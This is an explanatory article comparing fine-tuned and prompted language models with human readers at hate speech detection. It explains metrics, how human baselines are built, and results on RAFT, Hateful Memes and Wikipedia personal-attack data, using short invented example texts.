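# Can fine-tuned language models beat human readers at detecting hateful or biased text?

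## The task, the human baseline and the scores

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding whether a text attacks people because of a group they belong to. Moderators do this for social media companies, and annotators do it when they label texts for research datasets. Language models now do a growing share of both jobs. Much the same methods are used to find comments that are abusive in any way and sentences that slant a text that should be neutral. Researchers and companies have published comparisons in which a model scores higher than human readers on such tasks. Whether that means the model judges better than people do depends on who the readers were, what they had to decide and who marked their answers.

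Comparisons between models and human readers matter because people use them to decide who does the work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods", and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of the vendors that supply moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta has since defended the change by citing tests in which its models make fewer errors than people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, also points out that human review is too slow for the volume of posts, and that some moderators have suffered severe mental health problems from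 what they had to read. Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to label data, and Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, argue that this replacement needs a statistical justification for each task.

### Hate speech, toxicity and biased wording

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The UN's working definition covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. "People of that religion don't belong in this country" fits the definition, but a sneer at the religion's doctrines would not, because the definition excludes speech about tenets of faith, states and public officials.

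Röttger divides research definitions of hate speech into two families. The more common family is quasi-legal and defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being members. The protected groups vary by law. For example, one US statute protects military veterans, and the United Arab Emirates does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. The other family is subjective and counts whatever expresses hate or seems motivated by it, so each reader has to guess at the writer's state of mind. The text "I hate you" mentions no group, so it is at most abuse under a quasi-legal definition, but it may well be hate speech under a subjective one.

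Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. Much of the research on it relies on Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. "Only an idiot would write an article this bad" is toxic by this definition but is not hate speech. Röttger treats hate speech as a subset of abuse, and abuse as a subset of toxic content. Studies often ignore the distinction. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that ask about hate speech, measure it with the toxicity score and never mention the difference. Comparing people who judged hate speech with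 a classifier trained to detect toxicity has the same flaw, because the two tasks are different.

Text can be biased without insulting anyone or targeting a group. In "The minister finally admitted that the tax had failed", the words "finally admitted" present the failure as a fact and imply that the minister had been hiding it, whereas "said" would leave both points open. Biased wording is judged against a standard of neutrality, which encyclopedias and news organisations set out in their style rules, so editors are often the best judges of it.

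### From text to decision

Röttger recounts that pretrained transformers became the dominant method of hate speech detection from 2019 on. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. Turning one into a classifier takes two rounds of training. In pre-training, the network processes a lot of web text with some words blanked out, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the missing words well. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of texts that annotators have labelled.

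A new text then passes through four steps:

1. The program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The transformer's layers update each list using the others, so that a slur in a threat and the same slur in a quotation end up with different numbers.
3. A last layer reduces the result, a vector *h*, to a score *s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning has set *w* and *b*, together with the weights beneath them, so that texts labelled hateful score near 1 and the others near 0.
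4. The system flags the text if *s* reaches a threshold that a person has chosen.

A score of 0.8 generally does not mean that the text has an 80% chance of being hateful, or that 80% of people would call it hateful. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about Perspective, whose scores Jigsaw normalised on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike real discussions. They add that researchers have often chosen a different threshold for each study without explaining why; values between 0.5 and 0.7 are common. Perspective also scores the text alone, without information about its sender, its target or the rest of the conversation, some of which a human moderator may be able to look up.

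A platform also has to decide what to do with text that scores above the threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes the process in the comment software Talk, where the default threshold is 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator, who accepts or rejects it. The classifier selects the comments that the moderator then judges, so its accuracy alone would not measure how well the whole system works.

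Prompting a general language model involves no further training. The user writes an instruction that contains a definition, the text and a request for an answer, perhaps with a few worked examples, and a program extracts the label from the model's reply. To change the definition, the user rewrites the prompt, whereas the developer of a fine-tuned classifier would need new labels. This difference matters when comparing models with people, because a fine-tuned classifier has usually learned from thousands of labels by the same annotators whose labels it must then predict, and it picks up their conventions, including the odd ones. A person new to the test has had no such practice, and a prompted model is closer to that person's position, unless the test texts and their labels were in its pre-training data.

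### From votes to a reference label

Researchers score answers against a reference label, the label that counts as correct. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways to get one. A single expert can label everything, but this is feasible only for smaller datasets and builds that expert's leanings into the data. Two or three experts can label each text, with a further step, called adjudication, to settle their differences. The cheapest way is to collect labels from crowd workers, hired through an online platform, and combine them by a rule. The simplest rule takes the most common answer, called the majority label. More elaborate rules estimate each worker's reliability and weight the votes accordingly.

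All three assume that each text has one true label, which the votes reveal imperfectly. Uma and colleagues call this assumption an idealization at best, and they think it is misguided for offensive language because it puts one subjective reading above the others. Some disagreement comes from slips and misreadings, and more votes will cancel out much of this label noise. Where annotators have a settled difference of opinion, though, a majority label records only which opinion was more common among the people hired. Uma and colleagues call the alternative soft evaluation, which compares a model's output with the whole spread of votes. If one annotator in three calls "I hate you" hateful, the text's soft label is 0.33, and a classifier score of 0.60 is off by 0.27. Hard evaluation, which uses the majority label, would count the same score as an error at a threshold of 0.5, because most annotators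 chose "not hateful". Most published comparisons with people use hard evaluation.

### The scores on ten texts

The texts and numbers below are invented. Annotators A, B and C each judged whether the text is hateful, and their majority answer is the reference label. The human baseline is the score people get on the same task as the classifier, measured against the same reference labels. Here it comes from Reader D, who did not help make the labels. The classifier flags any text it scores at 0.5 or more.

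| | Text | A | B | C | Majority label | Classifier score | Reader D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "People of that religion don't belong in this country." | yes | yes | yes | hateful | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | "Women are too emotional to run anything." | yes | yes | no | hateful | 0.85 | yes |
| 3 | "I'm a gay man and I hated this film." | no | no | no | not hateful | 0.70 | no |
| 4 | "Another immigrant on benefits, what a surprise." | yes | no | yes | hateful | 0.65 | no |
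| 5 | "I hate you." | yes | no | no | not hateful | 0.60 | no |
| 6 | "Lock up your bikes, a foreign family has moved in." | no | yes | yes | hateful | 0.40 | no |
| 7 | "Only an idiot would write an article this bad." | no | no | no | not hateful | 0.30 | no |
| 8 | "This referee is blind." | no | no | no | not hateful | 0.20 | no |
| 9 | "The minister finally admitted that the tax had failed." | no | no | no | not hateful | 0.10 | no |
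| 10 | "What time does the match start?" | no | no | no | not hateful | 0.05 | no |

The classifier flags texts 1 to 5, and three of those five are hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, is 3/5 or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hateful texts that it flags, is 3/4 or 0.75, because it misses text 6. Reader D flags only texts 1 and 2, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50. Four of the ten texts are hateful, which is far above the base rate on a real platform, and the classifier's precision would be lower at that rate.

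F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so it is low when either is low. The classifier's F1 is 0.67 for the hateful class and 0.73 for the non-hateful class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two class scores, which is 0.70 for the classifier and 0.76 for D. Because macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, a classifier that labels everything "not hateful" cannot get a high macro-F1 on a dataset where hate is rare, though its accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) would be high.

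AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the classifier orders 21 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.875. D gave only yes-or-no answers, so half the pairs are tied and D's AUC is 0.75. D beats the classifier on accuracy (eight right answers to seven) and macro-F1 but trails it on AUC, partly because D was not asked to rank the texts.

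Agreement statistics compare annotators with each other, so they need no reference label. A and B give the same answer on seven of ten texts, but they would agree on some texts by chance. A says yes to 40% of the texts and B to 30%, so random answers at those rates would agree with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa divides the pair's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha, which Omar and colleagues use, works for any number of annotators and allows missing answers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Of the 30 pairs of votes on the same text, 8 differ (0.27), while the expected proportion for pairs drawn at random from all the votes is 0.46, so alpha is 0.42.

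Low agreement also limits how well any person can score. Individual annotators differ from the majority label too, as Omar and colleagues note, so a score means little without a human score to compare it with. In the table, A matches the majority on eight texts, and B and C on nine each. Even these figures are inflated, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

### Four choices behind a human baseline

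The most visible choice in setting a human baseline is who the readers are. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers obtained the human scores for well-known tests of language understanding. For six of the ten tasks in one such test, SuperGLUE, its creators hired crowd workers and kept only those who scored at or above the median in a practice round. Reported pay across the ten tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of the human scores. They want benchmark creators to publish how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what languages and expertise they had. For hate speech, it would also be useful to know whether the readers belong to the groups under attack and whether they recognise coded terms.

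In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions for annotators. Descriptive annotation asks for the annotator's own view ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"), while prescriptive annotation asks the annotator to apply a written rule ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"). An annotator can get the descriptive question wrong only by a slip, so it is odd to score those answers against anyone else's. Written rules can be long; the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. They can also differ from the published definition. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive someone away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions to annotators required only one of the two.

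The third choice is whose labels count as correct. The labels may come from a crowd majority, experts or a company's policy staff, and they may contain errors that a fine-tuned classifier has learned to repeat but a careful reader has not. Against the majority label in the table, D gets eight texts right and the classifier gets seven. Relabelling "I hate you" as hateful, which a subjective definition allows, reverses the two scores.

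Scoring the answers involves more than choosing a metric. A human score can be the average of several individuals' scores or the score of their joint vote, which is usually higher because the others can outvote one person's mistake. Declerck and colleagues found both methods within SuperGLUE, where on most tasks people had also answered only a small sample of the questions given to the systems. Another test, SQuAD 1.1, used one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the truth. Declerck and colleagues think this probably understated human performance.

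Two recent procedures test whether a model could take the place of a human annotator, without relying on one reference label for each text. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out a rule and applies it to one annotator at a time.

The test sets each annotator aside in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person does, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. If the model passes for at least half of the annotators, it may replace them. Omar and colleagues instead swap one human label per text for the model's and recompute alpha. By default, they let disagreement grow by at most a tenth. In the table, that would allow a rise from 0.58 to about 0.64, which puts the lowest acceptable alpha at about 0.36. They warn that a model can pass even if it disagrees with a smaller group of annotators, because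 their test draws the replaced label from the whole pool. For hate speech, that smaller group may be the people the texts attack.

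## Benchmarks that publish a human score

A benchmark is a public test with fixed texts, reference labels and scoring rules, which lets researchers compare a new model with earlier ones. Some benchmarks also include a human baseline, and researchers tend to call a model superhuman once it scores higher. Two well-known benchmarks with human baselines cover hate speech. RAFT includes a set of tweets, and Hateful Memes consists of pictures with words on them. On both, models have scored higher than people on one main figure but still trail them on another.

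### RAFT: 50 examples and five crowd workers

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collects eleven classification tasks of the kind people hand to a research assistant, such as sorting questions from bank customers or finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples, written instructions and a larger set of unlabelled test texts. Developers may use the examples to train or prompt a model however they like, then upload its labels for the test texts. Each task is scored by macro-F1, and the overall score is the plain average of the eleven.

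For the human baseline, Alex and colleagues tried to put people in the same position as the models. They hired crowd workers through the platform Surge, showed them 30 of the 50 examples and asked them to label the other 20. Workers who labelled at least ten, with at least median accuracy, went on to the test, where they could consult all 50 examples and search the web. Five workers labelled each of 100 texts drawn at random from the test set, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. One worker alone would probably score lower than this baseline, which combines the answers of five screened workers.

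The hate task takes its tweets from TweetEval, a collection of Twitter datasets, and covers only hate speech against immigrants and women. A tweet about immigrants counts only if they are its main target and it spreads or justifies hatred or violence, or aims to dehumanise, hurt or intimidate them. Offensive language is not enough. The rule for women is looser and includes stereotypes and objectification. "Women are too emotional to run anything" would be hate speech under these instructions, but "People of that religion don't belong in this country" would not, unless the writer meant immigrants. If the examples seemed to contradict the instructions, workers had to follow the examples. Alex and colleagues based the instructions on what the dataset's creators had published, so the workers may have applied a slightly different rule from the annotators who made the reference labels.

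The panel scored 0.722 on the hate task. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that Alex and colleagues prompted with the instructions and examples, scored 0.526. The table adds later methods and two simple points of comparison.

| | Average of 11 tasks | Hate task |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of five crowd workers | 0.735 | 0.722 |
| T-Few | 0.758 | 0.586 |
| PET | 0.696 | 0.483 |
| SetFit | 0.669 | 0.532 |
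| GPT-3, with examples | 0.627 | 0.526 |
| GPT-Neo, with examples | 0.481 | 0.554 |
| AdaBoost (counts of words and phrases) | 0.514 | 0.443 |
| Always the more common label | 0.331 | 0.366 |

GPT-3 scored much higher before the test. To choose its settings, Alex and colleagues held out one of the 50 examples at a time and had the model label it using the others. It scored 0.778 with 25 of the others in the prompt and 0.718 with all 49. (They then used 50 in the test by mistake.) The drop from 0.718 to 0.526 in the test is hard to explain by chance, even with only 50 examples, so the test tweets probably differ systematically from the examples. The trial score of 0.718 was almost the same as the panel's later result, so anyone who had compared those two scores would have concluded that GPT-3 and the panel were equally good.

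### A superhuman average

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, the first method to beat the human baseline on RAFT. T-Few starts from T0, a language model with 11 billion weights that had already been trained on many tasks written as instructions. It leaves those weights unchanged and trains only a small set of new numbers that scale values inside the network up or down. Training on a task's 50 examples took about half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2. The paper describes T-Few's average score of 0.758 as "super-human performance" and calls it accuracy, although RAFT's scores are macro-F1.

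T-Few's results against the panel vary widely by task. It scores higher on seven tasks and lower on four, and its largest loss, 0.136, is on hate speech. Its largest wins are on identifying unfair contract terms (0.750 against 0.627) and research papers about the safety of advanced AI (0.736 against 0.609). Alex and colleagues had classed both of these tasks as needing expert knowledge, which the crowd workers mostly lacked, and had asked other researchers to collect stronger human baselines. Over the other nine tasks, T-Few and the panel have the same average, 0.761. T-Few's overall lead therefore comes from two tasks for which the human readers were poorly chosen, and it is not evidence that the model classifies hateful tweets better than people do.

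The fine-tuned methods in the table learned from only 50 tweets, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a classifier trained on thousands would do. The methods are also old (T-Few dates from 2022), and the benchmark is no longer kept up to date with newer models. Hugging Face's *Ought*, the page of the non-profit behind RAFT, lists the leaderboard with a runtime error and a date in November 2023. Anyone rerunning the hate task would also need to check for leaked answers, because the reference labels for its test tweets were public elsewhere by 2021 and may be in the training data of recent models.

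### The sampling error on 100 texts

A score on 100 texts only roughly estimates how well the same readers would do on the full set. If people correctly label a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn texts, the 95% interval is about *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At 75% accuracy on 100 texts, that is 8.5 percentage points either way, so accuracy on the full set could plausibly be between 66.5% and 83.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many texts, and narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 800.

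This formula is for accuracy. Macro-F1 has no equally simple formula, but this one gives a fair idea of the size of the error. The interval for the panel's 0.722 on hate speech is about 0.63 to 0.81. T-Few's score of 0.586 comes from all 2,966 test tweets, so its error is below 0.02. That score is below the panel's interval, so people's lead on the hate task is probably real.

T-Few's lead on the average, by contrast, is small enough that the panel might have matched the model if Alex and colleagues had drawn other texts. Errors partly cancel out over eleven tasks, but the formula still gives an interval of roughly 0.024 either way for the human average, and T-Few is ahead by 0.023.

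This interval also doesn't account for the choice of workers, and another five people might have read the same tweets differently. That error is harder to calculate, and adding more texts would not fix it. A benchmark could report how much the score varies between panels of workers. It could also score the model on the same 100 texts as the people, so that an unusually hard sample would lower both scores.

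### Hateful Memes

Facebook released the Hateful Memes dataset in 2020 to test whether models can combine a picture with the words on it. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) gives the example "love the way you smell today", which is harmless on its own but mean when the picture shows a skunk. To stop models from relying on words or pictures alone, the creators added "benign confounders", which are hateful memes made harmless by replacing either the picture or the words. A model that flags certain phrases regardless of the picture will also flag the harmless version when only the picture has been replaced.

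People correctly labelled 84.7% of the memes in Facebook's competition, compared with 64.7% for the best model at the time. VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* describes these people as trained to recognise hate speech. *Vilio* (2020), a paper about one of the competition entries, reports the organisers' remark that the readers were not experts and that real human performance might be closer to 100%. Both descriptions can be true, since a short training does not make anyone an expert. If the organisers are right, a model could score above 84.7% and still do much worse than a careful and knowledgeable reader.

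The competition took place at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, and its organisers wrote it up in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021). More than 3,000 people entered. According to the host DrivenData's page, *Hateful Memes*, the top five entries reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84 on a fresh set of memes, with accuracies of 70% to 75%. The human AUC published with the dataset was 0.827, so an entrant could claim to have caught up with people while making far more mistakes than they did. *Vilio* comes close to doing this. It says its entry effectively closes the gap to human performance, based on its AUC, and then adds that its accuracy was only 75.4%.

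Zhong reports much higher figures, an accuracy of 86.8% and an AUC of 0.923, and describes the entry as the winning one. Both figures are above the human scores and far above the range that DrivenData gives for the official top five. The method probably explains this. Zhong noticed that many memes in the dataset share a picture or text with another meme, and that some form groups of three, in which meme A has the same picture as meme B and the same words as meme C. In the training data, A was hateful and B and C were harmless, because the dataset's creators made B and C as confounders by altering A.

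A program can find such groups by comparing images and text, without interpreting them. The groups made up about 40% of the test memes. On a set of memes with known labels, Zhong's rule was right about 98% of the time. Zhong labeled the test memes with this rule, added them to the training data, and used a similar rule for pairs. According to Zhong, the rules raised accuracy and AUC by more than 13%. Without them, the entry would have scored about as well as the official winners.

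Zhong acknowledges that the rules may be of little use in the real world, where people don't post a hateful meme together with two harmless variants. The human readers judged each meme by its content, so their 84.7% and the 86.8% measure different abilities. VentureBeat also reported accuracies of 85.6% and 85.8% from the public leaderboard and called them marginally better than human performance. Those entries are also missing from the official top five. Other entrants may have found the same pattern.

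### Ahead on AUC, behind on accuracy

Later models passed the human AUC without any such shortcut. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.866 for Flamingo-80B, a large model for images and text, and 0.870 for its own, much smaller system. *Visual Program Distillation* (2023) reports a higher AUC of 0.892, with an accuracy of 80.8%, for PaLI-X-VPD, a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

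| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | 0.827 |
| Best model at release, 2020 | 64.7% | 0.714 |
| Official top five, 2020 (new memes) | 70–75% | 0.79–0.84 |
| Retrieval-guided system, 2023 | 78.8% | 0.870 |
| PaLI-X-VPD, 2023 | 80.8% | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted, 2025 | 69.5% | 0.750 |

PaLI-X-VPD scores 4 points below people on accuracy but 6.5 points above them on AUC. Both results can hold because AUC measures how well a set of scores ranks hateful examples above harmless ones, and people who answer only yes or no can't rank examples within each answer.

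To see why, suppose we pick one hateful meme and one harmless meme at random. A reader's true positive rate (TPR) is their recall, the share of hateful memes they label hateful. Their true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless memes they label harmless.

1. With probability TPR × TNR, the reader says yes to the hateful meme and no to the harmless one. The pair is in the right order and earns 1.
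2. With probability TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR, the reader gives both memes the same answer. This is a tie and earns ½.
3. Otherwise the reader has the pair the wrong way round and it earns nothing.

The sum simplifies to (TPR + TNR) / 2, the average of the accuracy on hateful memes and the accuracy on harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, this equals plain accuracy. A model that scores every meme between 0 and 1 has almost no ties. If it scores a hateful meme 0.45 and a harmless one 0.10, it misses the hateful meme at a threshold of 0.5 but still gets full credit for ranking the pair correctly.

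With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags the same two texts as Reader D among the ten invented texts in the previous section. Its higher AUC (0.875 to D's 0.75) therefore comes entirely from how it ranked the other eight.

If PaLI-X-VPD also had to answer yes or no, its AUC would fall to about its accuracy, 0.81, and people would be ahead on both measures. A fairer comparison would ask people for a graded answer or use the share of a panel that says yes, as researchers did with personal attacks on Wikipedia. Another would set the model's threshold so that it wrongly flags as many harmless memes as people do, then compare how many hateful memes each catches.

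A further problem with the human AUC (82.65) is that it cannot come from the same yes-or-no answers to the whole test set as the human accuracy (84.70). *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that 490 of the 1,000 memes in the original test set are hateful. With that split, accuracy and an AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers can differ by at most one percentage point, but the published figures differ by two. The AUC must therefore come from different memes or a different calculation, so the accuracy is the safer figure to compare with.

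AUC is still a useful measure of a model. If moderators work through a queue from the highest score down, a good ranking puts more hateful memes in front of them early. But a system that deletes posts automatically needs a threshold, and users notice the posts it wrongly deletes or leaves up.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on hateful memes mostly compare models with other models. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) still credited PaLI-X-VPD's method with state-of-the-art performance on the dataset. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports an AUC 5.75% above that of the best model in its comparison, and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports state-of-the-art detection on three meme benchmarks. In these papers, "state of the art" means better than earlier models, not necessarily better than the human baseline,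 which is still the one from 2020.

*Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (Anaissi, Akram and colleagues, 2025) includes the human scores but treats them as an upper bound, although several models had passed the human AUC two years earlier. Its system extracts the words from a meme, describes the picture, looks up similar labelled memes, and generates and answers follow-up questions. It reached an accuracy of 73.5% and an AUC of 0.784, which is better than GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt but worse than the fine-tuned models of 2023, which the paper leaves out of its comparison.

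Hee and Lee (2025) note in *Demystifying Hateful Content* that large general models prompted without examples often do worse than smaller ones fine-tuned for the task. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) prompted newer models to label HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 78.8% of 354 test memes correctly. The retrieval-guided system of 2023, which was trained on HarMeme's training labels, had reached 87%.

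A test of 354 memes has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may still have little to do with how well either model interprets memes. HarMeme labels memes as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and researchers usually merge the last two. The line between harmless and partially harmful is a convention of this dataset, and only the fine-tuned model had labelled examples, about 3,000 of them, to learn it from.

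## Comparing a classifier with individual annotators

A majority label is the same whether the annotators split ten to zero or six to four. Researchers who keep every vote can compare a model with one reader or a panel of any size, and count how many people disagree with each of its decisions. Models do well in some of these comparisons, partly because the reference label combines many people's opinions while a single reader gives only one.

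### Twenty answers for each comment

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) compared a classifier with panels of one to ten crowd workers. Workers on Crowdflower judged whether comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, contained a personal attack or harassment. This category is broader than hate speech, since an attack need not mention any group ("you suck" was one of the examples on the form). Workers had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test before they could continue. Agreement among those who passed was moderate, with an alpha of 0.45.

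Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks. To get more of them, Wulczyn and colleagues also collected comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block, and 17% of these were attacks. For the comparison with people they took 4,000 comments from each source and collected 20 answers to each. Then they proceeded as follows:

1. For each comment, they drew ten answers at random and used the majority of those ten as the reference label.
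2. From the other ten answers they drew a panel of one to ten. The panel's prediction was the share of its members who said yes, so a single reader could give only 0 or 1, while a panel of three could also give 1/3 or 2/3.
3. They calculated the AUC of the panel's predictions, and of the classifier's scores, against the reference labels.
4. They also ordered the comments by the share of yes answers among the first ten, and measured how closely the panel and the classifier reproduced that order. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.
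5. They repeated the random split 25 times and averaged the results.

| | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reader | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 readers | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 readers | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 7 readers | 0.978 | 0.699 |
| 10 readers | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.660 |

In this design, no answer is scored against a label it helped set, which avoids a flaw in many human baselines. The "one reader" is a different worker from comment to comment, so the first row describes a typical worker rather than the best one.

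Wulczyn and colleagues conclude that their classifier is as good as three crowd workers combined. Its AUC matches that of five workers, since the difference of 0.001 is well within the random variation between splits. Its rank correlation falls between those of three and five workers.

### A classifier that counts characters

Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier was a logistic regression, not a language model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1, using the same formula as the last layer of a fine-tuned transformer. The inputs were counts of character sequences up to five characters long. "Idiot" contains "idi" and "diot", for example, and some of these sequences survive when a user misspells the word to get past a filter. The sequence "thank" was also important to the classifier.

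A program like this has no information about how the words in a sentence relate to each other. It can learn that some strings are common in comments that crowd workers label as attacks, but it would have little basis for flagging "Lock up your bikes, a foreign family has moved in". It still beat a single human reader by almost 9 points of AUC, so a model can outscore an individual annotator without understanding the text.

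The task suited the method because many personal attacks contain an obvious insult. Workers could also mark on the form that an attack was only reported or quoted, but Wulczyn and colleagues didn't use that detail. So the classifier didn't have to tell an insult from a complaint about one, which is hard to do by counting characters.

The classifier also had a large training set, with roughly 69,000 comments and about ten votes on each. Wulczyn and colleagues used these votes in two ways. If seven of ten workers called a comment an attack, the first method labeled it an attack, while the second gave it a score of 0.7. The second method raised the rank correlation from 0.592 to 0.667 on a separate set of comments. It also slightly improved the prediction of the majority label, even though the first method had trained the classifier on exactly that label.

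### Pooled opinions and graded scores

A panel has two advantages over a single reader in the table above. It averages out one person's slips and unusual opinions, and it gives a graded answer, which helps its AUC. Wulczyn and colleagues did not measure these advantages separately, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of their size. Suppose each reader recognises 80% of attacks and correctly clears 97% of other comments, and readers make their mistakes independently.

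| Invented readers | AUC |
|---|---|
| One reader, yes or no | 0.885 |
| Three readers, majority answer only | 0.947 |
| Three readers, number of yes votes | 0.991 |

Pooling three opinions into one yes-or-no answer adds 0.062, and counting the votes adds another 0.044. The real panel of three reached only 0.955, presumably because real readers tend to misjudge the same comments.

The classifier has both advantages over a single reader, since it learned from pooled votes and gives graded scores. As with the hateful memes, its lead would shrink if it also had to answer yes or no. The single worker's AUC of 0.885 equals an accuracy of 88.5% averaged over the two classes, attacks and other comments. The classifier's best possible average depends on how its scores are distributed, which the AUC alone does not determine. If the scores for attacks and for other comments followed two bell curves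 of equal width, an AUC of 0.972 would correspond to an average of about 91%, and the lead would be less than 3 points instead of almost 9.

The classifier did less well at the threshold Wulczyn and colleagues used. They chose 0.425 because it makes false alarms and missed attacks roughly equal in number, which is useful for estimating how common attacks are. On random comments, precision and recall were both 0.63, so more than a third of the comments it flagged were not attacks according to the crowd, and it missed more than a third of the comments the crowd considered attacks. Its average accuracy on the two classes was 81%, lower than the single worker's 88.5%. The comparison is rough, because the worker's figure comes from a different mix of comments and another threshold would have given the classifier a better average. But a moderator using the classifier at this threshold would not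 have had the equivalent of three people reading each comment.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, generalise this comparison by defining a classifier's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined judgement matches its performance. For the Wikipedia classifier, this is about five on AUC and four or five on rank correlation. Rater equivalence is easier to interpret than an AUC of 0.972, but it depends on the measure and on the people the classifier is compared with. The combined judgement of five crowd workers who disagree a lot may be less useful than that of one experienced moderator. Wulczyn and colleagues note that they knew little about their workers, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's community.

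Resnick and colleagues also object to scoring a classifier against a majority vote when no definitive answer exists. They recommend scoring it against one rater at a time and averaging the results. The classifier then loses credit whenever it disagrees with a rater, even one in the minority.

### The alternative annotator test

The first section outlined the alternative annotator test, which decides whether a model may take the place of a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets out the calculation for a single annotator, whom we can call J:

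1. For each text, find the share of the other annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as J.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as J's, and give J a point if J's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all texts. Call the model's average *ρ*(model) and J's average *ρ*(J).
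4. Test whether *ρ*(model) is significantly greater than *ρ*(J) − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test statistic is *t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*), where *d* is the average of J's points minus the model's points, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences and *n* is the number of texts. The model wins against J if *t* is far enough below zero.

Researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The recommended allowance in the model's favor is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. It is largest for experts because their time costs the most.

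A model can win against an annotator who agrees with the others slightly more than it does. Suppose that, over 100 texts, J agrees better with the other annotators on eight, the model agrees better on six, and the remaining 86 are ties. J is slightly ahead, with *d* = 0.02. The standard deviation is 0.375, so with an allowance *ε* of 0.1, *t* is (0.02 − 0.1) / 0.0375 = −2.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, and the model wins. If the result were the same for each of three annotators, the model would pass the whole test. Passing may justify using the model to save money, but it is not evidence of better judgement. For a claim that a model outperforms people, the paper recommends setting *ε* to zero, and the model in this example would then fail.

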